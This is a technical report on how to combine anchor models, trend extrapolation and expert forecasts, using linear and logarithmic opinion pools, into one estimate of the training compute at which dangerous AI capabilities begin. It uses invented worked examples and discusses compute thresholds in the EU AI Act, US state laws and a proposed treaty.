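# Combining anchor models, trend extrapolation and expert judgment into one estimate of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous

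## Three kinds of estimate of the training compute at which danger begins

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic computers do to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so the European Union and three US states use training compute to decide which models their safety laws cover, and some researchers want a treaty to cap it. Setting such a cap requires an estimate of onset compute, the training compute at which a specified dangerous capability first appears, given the algorithms of a stated year. Estimates come from models that use the human brain or evolution as a reference point, from extrapolated trends, and from panels of experts. They differ by orders of magnitude and rest partly on the same evidence. Different rules for combining them into one probability distribution can lead to very different caps.

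### Compute, probability and the cap

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The EU's AI Act, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, counts "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast it is done. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^20 FLOP/s for a million seconds, a little under twelve days, performs 10^26 FLOP.

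Estimates of the training compute at which danger begins range from about 10^24 FLOP to more than 10^40, so forecasters work with the exponent. On this log10 scale, 10^26 FLOP is 26. An increase of 1 is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, and an increase of 0.5 is a factor of about three.

Let X be the log10 of onset compute. X is unknown, so a source gives a probability distribution for it. The cumulative probability F(x) is the probability that X is at most x, and it rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. The density is the slope of F, and it is highest around the most likely values of X. The quantile Q(p) is the value of x at which F(x) equals p. The median is Q(0.5), and X is equally likely to fall below or above it.

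Under a cap of c FLOP, a developer can reach the dangerous capability without breaking the rule if onset compute is below c, which has probability F(log10 c). The policymaker chooses a tolerance t, the highest probability of onset below the cap that she will accept, and the highest cap she can set is then 10^Q(t). No forecasting method supplies t, which depends on how bad the danger is and how much useful AI the cap would forbid.

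An invented source might give a normal distribution on the log10 scale, with mean 30 and standard deviation 2. For a normal distribution, Q(p) = mean + z(p) × standard deviation, where z is −1.645 for 5% and −2.326 for 1%. A tolerance of 5% gives a cap at 26.71, or about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A tolerance of 1% gives 25.35, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 23 times lower. If the standard deviation were 3 instead, the median would still be 10^30 FLOP, but the cap at 5% would drop to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap therefore depends at least as much on the spread of a source's distribution as on its central estimate, so a median alone is of little use for setting one.

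### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The compute thresholds now in law trigger duties but do not prohibit anything. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore carries systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, consolidated text of July 2026). The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission's *Recital 111* describes compute as one of several approximations for what a model can do.

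The American state laws set a threshold ten times higher. California's statute, reproduced in the law archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition in the amended version that the governor signed in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on 6 July 2026, also uses this definition and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers above the threshold must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they may train models of any size.

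The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Some models that already existed in 2025 exceed the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example of a training limit a thousand times higher, 10^27 FLOP, along with a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a finished model runs.

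Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and that a threshold set too high could do enormous harm, so they suggest a conservative one. In this report's terms, they chose a very low tolerance without writing down the distribution. That is defensible when time is short, but it leaves a negotiator who prefers 10^25 or 10^26 with nothing to check the figure against.

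### Anchor models

An anchor model infers required compute from a reference quantity. The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the algorithms of 2020. According to the guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, copies of such a model would together change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. When Cotra wrote the report, the most compute-intensive training run of the previous year, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, had used about 10^23 FLOP.

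Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s over 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, this is 10^24 FLOP. She then raised the estimate by about three orders of magnitude, for three reasons. Machine learning needs far more data than a child does (she put AlphaStar's training at 10,000 lifetimes of experience), human artefacts usually cost much more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces or language that a model has to learn. She called the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary.

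The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average population of 10^21 creatures, each computing about as fast as a nematode worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds this gives 10^41 FLOP.

Between these extremes lie anchors that use the brain's speed instead of its history. Their formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation that the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. P is its number of adjustable parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points it needs, with K and α taken from the study of existing systems. H, the horizon, is the amount of experience that makes up one data point: how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Cotra regarded H as her largest source of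 uncertainty and allowed it to range from one second to several years. Epoch AI gives the resulting centres as about 10^32 FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10^34 for medium ones and 10^37 for long ones. A further anchor, at about 10^33, sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome.

Epoch AI notes in a separate review of AI forecasts that the estimates run from 10^24 FLOP, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10^52 FLOP, at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra combined them using weights she chose by judgment. She also reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained the model, so she set the probability below that level to zero and discounted higher levels, up to 10^27 FLOP, by progressively less. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and little from most of the other anchors.

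The obvious objection to this method is that the same brain yields two reference quantities seventeen orders of magnitude apart, and biological evidence does not establish which is relevant. However, the anchors provide an estimate that does not depend on how well any current model scores on a test, and a forecaster who uses them has to take very high requirements seriously. Those are good reasons to keep an anchor model among the sources, but they give little support for the exact shape of its lower tail, which comes largely from Cotra's adjustments.

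### Trend extrapolation

Trend extrapolation starts from existing models. The analyst plots a measure of their capability against log10 training compute, fits a line or curve, picks the score at which she believes danger begins, and reads off the compute where the curve reaches that score. The approach has some support from scaling laws, the finding that performance improves fairly regularly as training compute grows.

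Suppose, with invented numbers, that models gain 10 points on a hacking test for each order of magnitude of compute, that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores 50, and that 60 marks the dangerous level. The estimate of where danger begins is then 10^27 FLOP. If the slope is 8 points instead, the estimate becomes 10^27.25, a shift of less than a factor of two. If the slope is 10 but the dangerous level is 70, it becomes 10^28.

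The standard error of the fit covers the slope and the scatter of the points, but not the choice of 60 over 70, the possibility that the curve bends beyond the data, or the chance that the test measures the wrong thing. Extrapolations therefore tend to produce narrow distributions, partly because the method leaves out these uncertainties. This matters a great deal for a cap, because a narrow distribution gives little probability to danger beginning well below the central estimate. The models in the plot must also use algorithms from the same period. If the larger models are also newer, the fitted slope overstates the effect of compute, because some of the gains came from better algorithms.

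### Expert judgment

Surveys and panels are the most direct way to obtain a probability, but the least convenient for compute because most of their questions are about dates. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that published AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 50% by 2047 for AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people. As of December 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave 50% by 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A group of 33 superforecasters, who have strong records on political questions, gave only 25% by 2048 under the same definition of AGI, though they answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

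Some of that spread is real disagreement and some comes from wording. The researchers who gave a 50% chance of AI being able to do "all tasks" by 2047 gave only a 20% chance of "all occupations" being automatable by 2079, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. 80,000 Hours found none of the groups especially reliable. Company leaders see the next systems first but have reasons to exaggerate, researchers know the technology but are not trained forecasters, and forecasters have good records on short-term events that may have little in common with this one.

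To turn dates into compute, the analyst also needs a forecast of the largest training run in each year. If a panel gives 25% by 2030 and she expects the largest run by then to use 10^28.5 FLOP, she places the panel's 25% quantile at 10^28.5 FLOP. With a lower forecast of spending, she might place it at 10^27.5. Her assumption about budgets and chip prices would then have moved the lower tail by a factor of ten, with no change in the panel's answer. A treaty body that runs its own panel would do better to ask for FLOP at stated probabilities, which avoids the conversion. Epoch AI points out that expert forecasts may also take the explicit models as inputs, which leads to double counting.

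### Making the sources answer one question

These sources should be pooled only if they describe the same quantity, and published estimates rarely do. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own averages, because the forecasts it averaged define advanced AI differently.

The estimates differ most in the event they describe. Transformative AI is a far higher bar than the dangers that legislators name. AGORA's text of the California law lists expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escape from a developer's control. A model could do one of these without being close to causing change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If a policymaker cares about the first of several dangerous capabilities to appear, its onset compute is the minimum of their separate onsets. The probability that it has appeared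 by any compute level x is therefore at least as high as the probability for any single capability on the list. An estimate for transformative AI alone will therefore usually understate the probability of danger at low levels of compute, which a cap needs to take into account. There is no standard correction, but the analyst can ask the source a new question or shift its distribution toward lower compute by an amount that she states and defends.

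Cotra's distribution assumes the algorithms of 2020, and she stressed that the distribution for later years would put more probability on low levels of compute. The size of this shift is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, which would reduce it by 0.6 to 0.9 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2026. A median of 10^30 FLOP under 2020 algorithms would then fall to about 10^29.1 to 10^29.4. One study she relied on found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition from 2012 to 2018. At that pace, the reduction would be 1.6 orders of magnitude and the median would fall to about 10^28.4.

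Closely related is the difference between physical and efficiency-adjusted compute. Physical compute is the number of operations that the chips perform. Efficiency-adjusted compute, often called effective compute, multiplies that number by the gain in algorithms since a base year:

log10(effective compute) = log10(physical compute) + g × (years since the base year)

where g is progress in orders of magnitude per year. Say that algorithms in 2026 are ten times as efficient as in 2020. Then an estimate of 10^29 effective FLOP on a 2020 base and an estimate of 10^28 physical FLOP in 2026 are the same estimate, though on paper they look a factor of ten apart. A treaty should use physical compute, because inspectors can count chips and hours and cannot count ingenuity. The price is that a fixed cap grows looser with time. At the pace of the image-recognition study the cap would have to fall by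 almost half every year to keep the same probability of onset below it.

Even the total for physical compute depends on what is counted. The European Commission's recital includes the generation of synthetic training data. The three state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further training after the main run. *Keep the Future Human* counts the compute of the larger model when a small model is distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs. This can raise the total many times over.

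An invented example shows why this preparation must come before pooling. One source estimates the onset of expert-level help with biological weapons and gives a 90% probability that it lies below 10^27 FLOP. Another estimates the onset of transformative AI and gives 10% for the same level. Suppose both are right. Their average, 50%, is not the probability of either event. It also isn't the probability that at least one occurs below 10^27 FLOP, which is 90% or more, or that both do, which is 10% or less. It is only the probability that an event chosen from the two by coin toss occurs below that level. A regulator worried about biological weapons would read 50% when the right number is 90%. If both sources had estimated the same event, 50% would at least have been a compromise between rival answers.

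### The running example

The following sections test each pooling method on the same three sources. **All the numbers are invented** and are not a forecast. They were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and to give a pattern of disagreement like the one above. In this example, an analyst has already adjusted the sources to the same dangerous capability, the same year's algorithms, and physical compute, so any remaining differences are disagreements about one quantity. Each source has a normal distribution on the log10 FLOP scale, and all three have equal weight.

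| Source | Mean (log10 FLOP) | Standard deviation | Median onset compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | 32 | 3 | 10^32 FLOP | 1/3 |
| Trend extrapolation | 27 | 1 | 10^27 FLOP | 1/3 |
| Expert panel | 28 | 2 | 10^28 FLOP | 1/3 |

About two thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. That range is 10^29 to 10^35 FLOP for the anchor model, 10^26 to 10^28 for the trend extrapolation, and 10^26 to 10^30 for the panel. The normal shape is a simplification that leaves some probability on compute levels developers have already reached. Cotra would have removed that probability.

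The three estimates differ widely on the probability that onset compute lies below 10^27 FLOP. It is 4.8% in the anchor model, 31% in the panel's estimate and 50% in the trend extrapolation.

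## Averaging the probabilities: the linear pool

The simplest way to combine the three sources in the running example is to average their probabilities. At 10^27 FLOP the average is 28.5%. Repeating this at every level of compute produces a new cumulative curve, the linear pool. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, call it the most intuitive strategy but say that no strategy suits every occasion. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone, who considered a group that must make a joint decision and whose members agree on what they want but not on the probabilities.

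With sources numbered 1 to n, and weights w that are at least zero and add up to one, the pool is

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

The densities combine in the same way, and the result needs no rescaling. Drawing a value of X from the pool is equivalent to picking a source at random, with the weights as the probabilities, and then drawing X from that source's distribution.

### Mean and variance

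The mean of the pool, μ, is the weighted average of the sources' means. To find the variance, start with the expected value of X². A source with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ has an expected X² of σₖ² + μₖ², and the pool's expected X² is the weighted average of these. Subtracting μ² gives

variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The left-hand sum is the average variance within the sources. The right-hand sum is the variance between their means, which forecasters call disagreement. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that a similar split holds for any proper scoring rule, which is a penalty for bad forecasts that forecasters expect to minimize by reporting honestly.

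In the running example, the mean is (32 + 27 + 28)/3 = 29. The variance within sources is (9 + 1 + 4)/3 = 4.67, and the variance between their means is (9 + 4 + 1)/3, also 4.67. The total variance is 9.33, so the standard deviation is about 3.06, slightly larger than even the anchor model's.

The pool is skewed toward high values. The trend extrapolation and the panel put most of their probability between 25 and 31, and the anchor model adds a long tail above that. The median is therefore about 28.1, almost an order of magnitude below the mean. Reporting only "29, give or take 3" would lead readers to place the median about seven times too high in FLOP.

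### If exactly one source is right

The main argument for the linear pool has three premises:

- Exactly one source rests on assumptions that hold.
- If a source's assumptions hold, its distribution is the correct one, and the other sources add nothing to it.
- Each weight is the probability that the assumptions of that source are the ones that hold.

By the law of total probability, the probability that X ≤ x is the sum, over the sources, of the probability that a source is right times the probability that X ≤ x if that source is right. This sum is the linear pool, and under these premises any rule that gives a different answer is a mistake. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues make the same connection in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, where the weights become the probabilities of the models.

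The premises fit some disagreements well. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, for example, lie so far apart that they can hardly both be right.

Treating the weights as probabilities that each source is right works badly for an expert panel. Its members may have read the anchor report and looked at the trend before answering, so the panel and the trend could both be right. Suppose the panel's members believed the trend extrapolation with probability 58% and the anchor model with probability 42%, and had no other information. They would report 31% at 10^27 FLOP, as in the running example. An analyst who weighted the three sources equally would in effect give 53% of the weight to the trend and 47% to the anchor model, which is a small distortion. But if the panel had copied the trend, the trend would carry two thirds of the weight, and the pooled probability at 10^27 FLOP would be 35% instead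 of the 27% from an even split between the trend and the anchor model.

All the sources could also be wrong, since the trend might not continue and the brain might be a poor guide. To allow for this, the weights on the available sources should add up to less than one. Koliander and colleagues describe a generalized linear pool that includes one further distribution, which the analyst can use for "none of the above" and make broad enough to reflect her uncertainty. Averaging works less well when several sources are partly right. For example, a trend might have the correct slope but the wrong danger level, and the panel might have noticed the error. Averaging then discards the information that one source provides about another.

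So the argument is strong when the pool contains only rival models, but weak when it also includes people. The best remedy is to ask the panel how likely each model's assumptions are to be true, and to use the answers as the models' weights. Where that is impossible, the linear pool is still usable, but the argument's interpretation of the weights does not apply to the panel's weight.

### McConway's theorem

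Another defence of the linear pool does not depend on any source being right. Suppose one delegation to a treaty body has the sources' full distributions, and another has only their probabilities for two bands, below and above 10^27 FLOP. After pooling, both should arrive at the same probability of onset below 10^27, and the linear pool ensures that they do if they use the same weights.

McConway proved in 1981 that only weighted averages avoid this in general. If there are at least three possible outcomes and the order of pooling and simplifying must never affect the result, the rule has to be a linear pool. Statisticians call this requirement marginalization. Koliander and colleagues prove a version for densities that also requires the pool to match the sources whenever they all agree. Without that condition, the rule may also include the fixed distribution described above.

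In the running example, both delegations get 28.5% from the linear pool. With a geometric mean, rescaled so the probabilities sum to one, the delegation with two bands would get 22% and the delegation with full densities 34.5%. The same property makes it possible to combine a panel that answered only one question ("how likely is onset below 10^27 FLOP?") with sources that supplied whole curves.

This helps considerably in a negotiation, where the parties will want to check one another's arithmetic, but it is not evidence of accuracy. Koliander and colleagues point out that adopting a single source and ignoring the rest satisfies ten of the twelve axioms they consider, though nobody would recommend combining opinions that way.

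### Probabilities or log-odds

Many forecasters prefer to average log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. If two experts give 1% and 10%, this method gives about 3.2%, while the plain average is 5.5%. Alex Mennen's forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the plain average is the better rule of thumb.

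Mennen's main example has three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, the combined probability of each event should be a third, which is what the plain average gives. Averaging log-odds gives 32.5% for each, which adds up to 97.5% instead of 100%. Mennen also relies on the one-source-is-right argument, with the condition that the reader cannot tell which expert is right even after seeing the numbers.

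His remaining point is that an unreliable source can distort the average of log-odds far more than the plain average. A probability cannot go below zero, so one source among three can shift the plain average by at most a third, but log-odds have no lower limit. If two sources give 10% for onset below some level of compute and another gives one in a billion, the plain average is 6.7%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 0.02%. Someone setting a cap should give more weight than that to the possibility that the two higher estimates are right.

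Several commenters disagreed. SimonM replied that the question is empirical, and that averaging log-odds or taking the median had far outperformed the mean in the cases he cared about, including Metaculus forecasts. Another forum post, *Aggregating forecasts*, describes a test on real forecasts in which the geometric mean of the odds, pushed further toward 0 or 1 by a fitted factor, beat the mean, the median and the logarithmic pool.

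Another commenter simulated experts who look at the same stream of evidence, each at a random time. Averaging log-odds did better because it gives extreme views more influence, and the experts who looked later tend to have more extreme views and know more. Mennen accepted this as a compelling case. A simpler case for averaging log-odds involves a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, the plain average is one in 100, which is absurd. But a further commenter noted that the odd one out is sometimes the only person who has looked up the answer.

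One commenter proposed rescaling the probabilities that don't sum to 1 so that they do. Mennen answered that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C. In his example, asking about them would always raise the probability of A.

The empirical evidence for averaging log-odds comes from single yes-or-no questions that were later resolved. Onset compute could fall in any of many bands, and nobody has a record of past onsets on which to test a rule. An analyst could make the band probabilities sum to one by averaging log-odds only for cumulative probabilities and then subtracting to get the bands, but she would get a different answer if she started from the bands. The plain average gives the same answer either way, which is an advantage for estimating compute that it lacks in a forecasting tournament.

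### Independent evidence

A linear pool never gives a probability outside the range of its sources, though the right answer sometimes lies outside it. Mennen concedes this with an example. Two experts start from a probability of 50%, each finds independent evidence against a claim, and each moves to 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the claim, so the combined evidence is 9 to 1 against it and the probability should be 10%, but the average is 25%. If both had instead started from 10% and risen to 25% on independent evidence, the right answer would have been 50%.

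Koliander and colleagues show that the correct rule for independent evidence of this kind is to multiply the sources' densities and divide out their shared starting distribution, so that it counts only once. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools*, a 1991 paper by DeGroot and Mortera, also covers this case and derives the best linear weights for people whose data are not independent.

Suppose that the trend extrapolation and the panel in the running example rested on independent evidence and a flat starting distribution. Multiplying their densities would give a mean of 27.2 and a standard deviation of 0.89, narrower than either source. A linear pool of the two has a mean of 27.5 and a standard deviation of 1.66, so if the evidence is independent, the pool discards much of the information in it.

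Satopää and his co-authors model forecasters whose information partly overlaps, and find that how far to push their average toward 0 or 1 depends on the overlap. Panel members who have studied the published trends rely on much of the same information as the trend extrapolation, so treating the two as independent would make the combined estimate overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, note that the ideal is to combine the evidence itself and issue one forecast from all of it. This is rarely possible because experts cannot say exactly what their opinions rest on, though a treaty body can at least ask them.

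### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if at least two of them have nonzero weight.

Averaging two calibrated forecasts can give a probability that is too close to 50%. Suppose an event happens half the time. One forecaster always knows the outcome in advance and says 0% or 100%, while another knows only the long-run frequency and always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but their average is 25% whenever the event doesn't happen and 75% whenever it does.

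The same holds for whole distributions. Gneiting and Ranjan show that if the sources are neither too wide nor too narrow, their linear pool is too wide. Krüger measures the excess for sources whose stated variance equals their average squared error over many questions. The variance of their linear pool exceeds the pool's average squared error by twice the average disagreement, because disagreement widens the pooled distribution and also makes the pooled mean more accurate.

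That gain in accuracy is the pool's main attraction, and it equals the disagreement whatever the outcome. If onset turned out to be at 27, the three means in the running example would have squared errors of 25, 0 and 1, or 8.67 on average. The pool's mean of 29 would have a squared error of 4, which is 4.67 lower. With onset at 33, the average would be 20.67 and the pool's error 16, again 4.67 lower. However, the gain is relative to the average source, and the best source may still do much better than the pool.

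These figures also suggest a reply to the charge that the pool is too wide. If the three sources were realistic, their average squared error would be 4.67 in the long run. If they also disagreed by 4.67 on average, the pool's average error would be zero, so its mean would have to be exactly right every time. That is not believable, so if sources regularly disagreed this much, at least one of them would have to be overconfident. One question cannot prove that a source is overconfident, but it is reasonable to suspect trend extrapolations, which leave out several kinds of uncertainty. Gneiting and Ranjan similarly argue that the linear pool works well in practice because real sources are often too narrow and its extra width corrects for that.

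Statisticians have proposed ways to remove the excess. Ranjan and Gneiting pass the pooled probability through an adjustable curve fitted to past outcomes. A regulator cannot fit such a curve for a danger that has not yet appeared. Knüppel and Krüger (2022), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, drop the disagreement term, leaving only the average variance within sources. In the running example this would cut the standard deviation from 3.06 to 2.16. Their case assumes that the sources state their variances correctly on average. If the sources do not, dropping the term removes the best available sign that something is wrong, so it is safer to keep the term when estimating onset compute.

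### New evidence

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and it turns out not to have the dangerous capability. Everyone now knows that X is above 27. What is the probability that onset lies below 10^28 FLOP?

If the analyst updates the pool she already has, she gets 26.9%. If she updates each source first and then pools them with the original equal weights, she gets 33.5%. The order should not matter, since the evidence is the same. The linear pool lacks the property that guarantees this, called external Bayesianity, though the logarithmic pool has it. According to Koliander and colleagues, the only way to have both external Bayesianity and marginalization is to use a single source and ignore the others.

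The conflict comes from holding the weights fixed. The trend extrapolation gave a 50% chance that the danger would appear by 10^27 FLOP, while the anchor model gave less than 5%. The danger did not appear, so the trend should lose some of its weight. If the analyst lowers that weight by the amount Bayes' rule requires, both routes give 26.9%.

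## Taking a geometric mean: the logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the analyst updates before or after pooling, and it does so with fixed weights. It multiplies the sources' densities, where the linear pool adds them. The analyst raises each density to the power of its source's weight, multiplies the results, and divides by a constant Z so that the total probability is one:

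f(x) = f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ ÷ Z

The weights are at least zero and add up to one, as before. With equal weights, the product is the ordinary geometric mean of the densities.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the sources' densities, so one very low density can cancel several high ones. It therefore puts most of its probability where all the sources overlap, whereas in a linear pool a single source can give a level of compute substantial probability.

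### The pool of normal sources

For a normal distribution with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, the logarithm of the density is −(x − μₖ)²/(2σₖ²) plus a constant. Raising the density to the power wₖ multiplies this logarithm by wₖ, and multiplying densities adds their logarithms. The logarithm of the pooled density is therefore

−½ Σ wₖ(x − μₖ)²/σₖ² + constant

This is a quadratic in x, so the pool is also normal. Statisticians call the inverse of the variance the precision. Completing the square gives

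pooled precision = Σ wₖ/σₖ²

pooled mean = Σ (wₖ/σₖ²)μₖ ÷ Σ (wₖ/σₖ²)

The pooled precision is the weighted average of the sources' precisions, and the pooled mean is an average of the sources' means in which each source counts in proportion to its weight times its precision.

In the running example, the precisions are 1/9 for the anchor model, 1 for the trend extrapolation and 1/4 for the panel. Their average is 0.454, which gives a variance of 2.20 and a standard deviation of 1.48. The precisions are in the ratio 4:36:9, so the mean is (4 × 32 + 36 × 27 + 9 × 28)/49 = 27.59, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The linear pool of the same sources had a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 3.06.

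The trend extrapolation has 36/49, or 73%, of the influence on the mean, although its weight is only a third. The panel has 18% and the anchor model 8%. Equal weights give the three densities equal exponents, but the densities differ greatly in steepness. Between 10^27 and 10^30 FLOP, the trend's density falls by a factor of 90 while the anchor model's rises by a factor of about 3, so the trend's fall far outweighs the anchor model's rise when the densities are multiplied. To give all three sources equal influence, the analyst would have to set weights in proportion to their variances, which gives 64% for the anchor model, 29% for the panel and 7% for the trend.

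Giving a narrow source more influence is reasonable if it is based on better information. But trend extrapolations are often narrow because they leave out several kinds of uncertainty. If including them doubled the trend's standard deviation to 2, the pool would move to a mean of 28.32 and a standard deviation of 2.22. The rule gives the most influence to the sources that omit the most uncertainty, which is a serious fault when some sources account for their errors more carefully than others.

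Disagreement between the sources' means does not affect the width of the logarithmic pool. If the anchor model's mean were 40 instead of 32, the logarithmic pool's mean would shift to 28.24, but its standard deviation would stay at 1.48. The linear pool's standard deviation would rise from 3.06 to 6.29. A reader who saw only the logarithmic pool could not tell whether the sources agreed.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' Bayesian evidence, whereas the rule for independent sources adds the evidence up. Applied to the trend and the panel with a flat starting distribution, that rule gave a mean of 27.2 and a standard deviation of 0.89. An equally weighted logarithmic pool of the two has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.26. Averaging is right if the two sources rest on the same evidence,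 and too cautious if they do not.

Real sources are rarely normal, and the shape chosen to describe them can change the pooled estimate. In *Combining probability distributions*, de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021) pooled six studies of HIV prevalence among men who have sex with men in Brazil, with estimates from about 7% to 24%. With equal weights, the pooled prevalence was 15.0% using beta distributions, a standard choice for proportions, and 12.2% using normal distributions, even though the two shapes gave nearly the same estimate and interval for any single study. The normal version came out lower because the studies with low prevalence tended to have small variances and so had more influence on the result. The pool multiplies the densities, so it depends on their values far from their own centres, where analysts have the least reason to trust the shape they picked.

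### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and everyone accepts that it lacks the dangerous capability. What is the probability that onset lies below 10^27 FLOP?

An analyst who has already pooled the estimates starts with a 34.5% probability below 10^27 and 14.2% below 10^26. She removes everything below 10^26 and rescales, so the probability below 10^27 becomes (34.5 − 14.2)/(100 − 14.2), or 23.7%.

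If she updates the sources first, the probabilities become 2.6% for the anchor model, 40.6% for the trend and 17.8% for the panel. Above 10^26, each density has only grown by a constant factor. The product therefore also changes by a constant factor, which the rescaling removes, so the pool again gives 23.7%. With the linear pool and fixed weights, the two orders of pooling and updating would give 19.4% and 20.3%.

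The same argument covers less decisive evidence. Let l(x) be the likelihood, the probability of the observation if onset were at x. Updating multiplies every source's density by l(x), so the product of the densities, each raised to its weight, gains a factor of l(x) raised to the sum of the weights. That sum is one, so the evidence counts once. If testers would miss the capability in 20% of cases, both routes give 26.1%. However, the guarantee requires the sources to agree on the likelihood. It no longer applies if the panel believes testers often miss dangerous capabilities and the trend's author believes they hardly ever do.

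This property is called external Bayesianity. It goes back to Albert Madansky's 1964 RAND paper, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, which proposed that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. Genest (1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula that satisfies this axiom (*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*). Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) described all the externally Bayesian formulas and gave conditions under which they reduce to a geometric average of the densities (*Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*).

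This helps a treaty body that will revise its estimate after each large training run, because delegations that use the same weights and likelihood will get the same result whether they pool or update first.

Alex Mennen, who defended the plain average in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, considers external Bayesianity undesirable when the weights stay equal. He argues that new evidence should change how far the analyst trusts each source, because some sources gave that evidence a higher probability than others did. A pool that updates correctly with unchanged weights discards that information.

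The statistician Dennis Lindley complained that the logarithmic pool's weights are inflexible, and the running example supports him. If the developer goes on to 10^27 FLOP and the danger still does not appear, the logarithmic pool is still dominated by the trend and gives a 40.2% probability of onset below 10^28 FLOP. The linear pool gave 26.9% for the same evidence once its weights followed Bayes' rule. Both are consistent, but only the linear pool's weights changed to reflect how well each source had predicted the evidence. Partly in response to Lindley's complaint, Faria and Smith extended external Bayesianity so that a group can also learn its weights.

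### The veto

The logarithmic pool multiplies the sources' probabilities together, so if any source with a weight above zero gives no probability to a range of compute, the pool gives it none either. This holds however small the weight and whatever the other sources report. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the rule's known limitations and notes that the analyst can exclude a source whose range is too narrow. If two sources' ranges did not overlap, the product would be zero everywhere and the pool would be undefined.

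Suppose the trend's author decides that onset below 10^26 FLOP is impossible and cuts off her distribution there. The probability of onset in that range falls from 11.3% to 6.0% in the linear pool. In the logarithmic pool, it falls from 14.2% to zero, even though the panel still gives that range 16%.

A veto is appropriate when the zero reflects a fact that everyone accepts, such as a finished training run that produced no danger. Many zeros are less justified. A survey form may offer 10^25 FLOP as its lowest answer, or a simulation of 10,000 draws may happen to produce none below 10^24. A developer who would benefit from a high cap could also use a zero to remove the whole lower tail.

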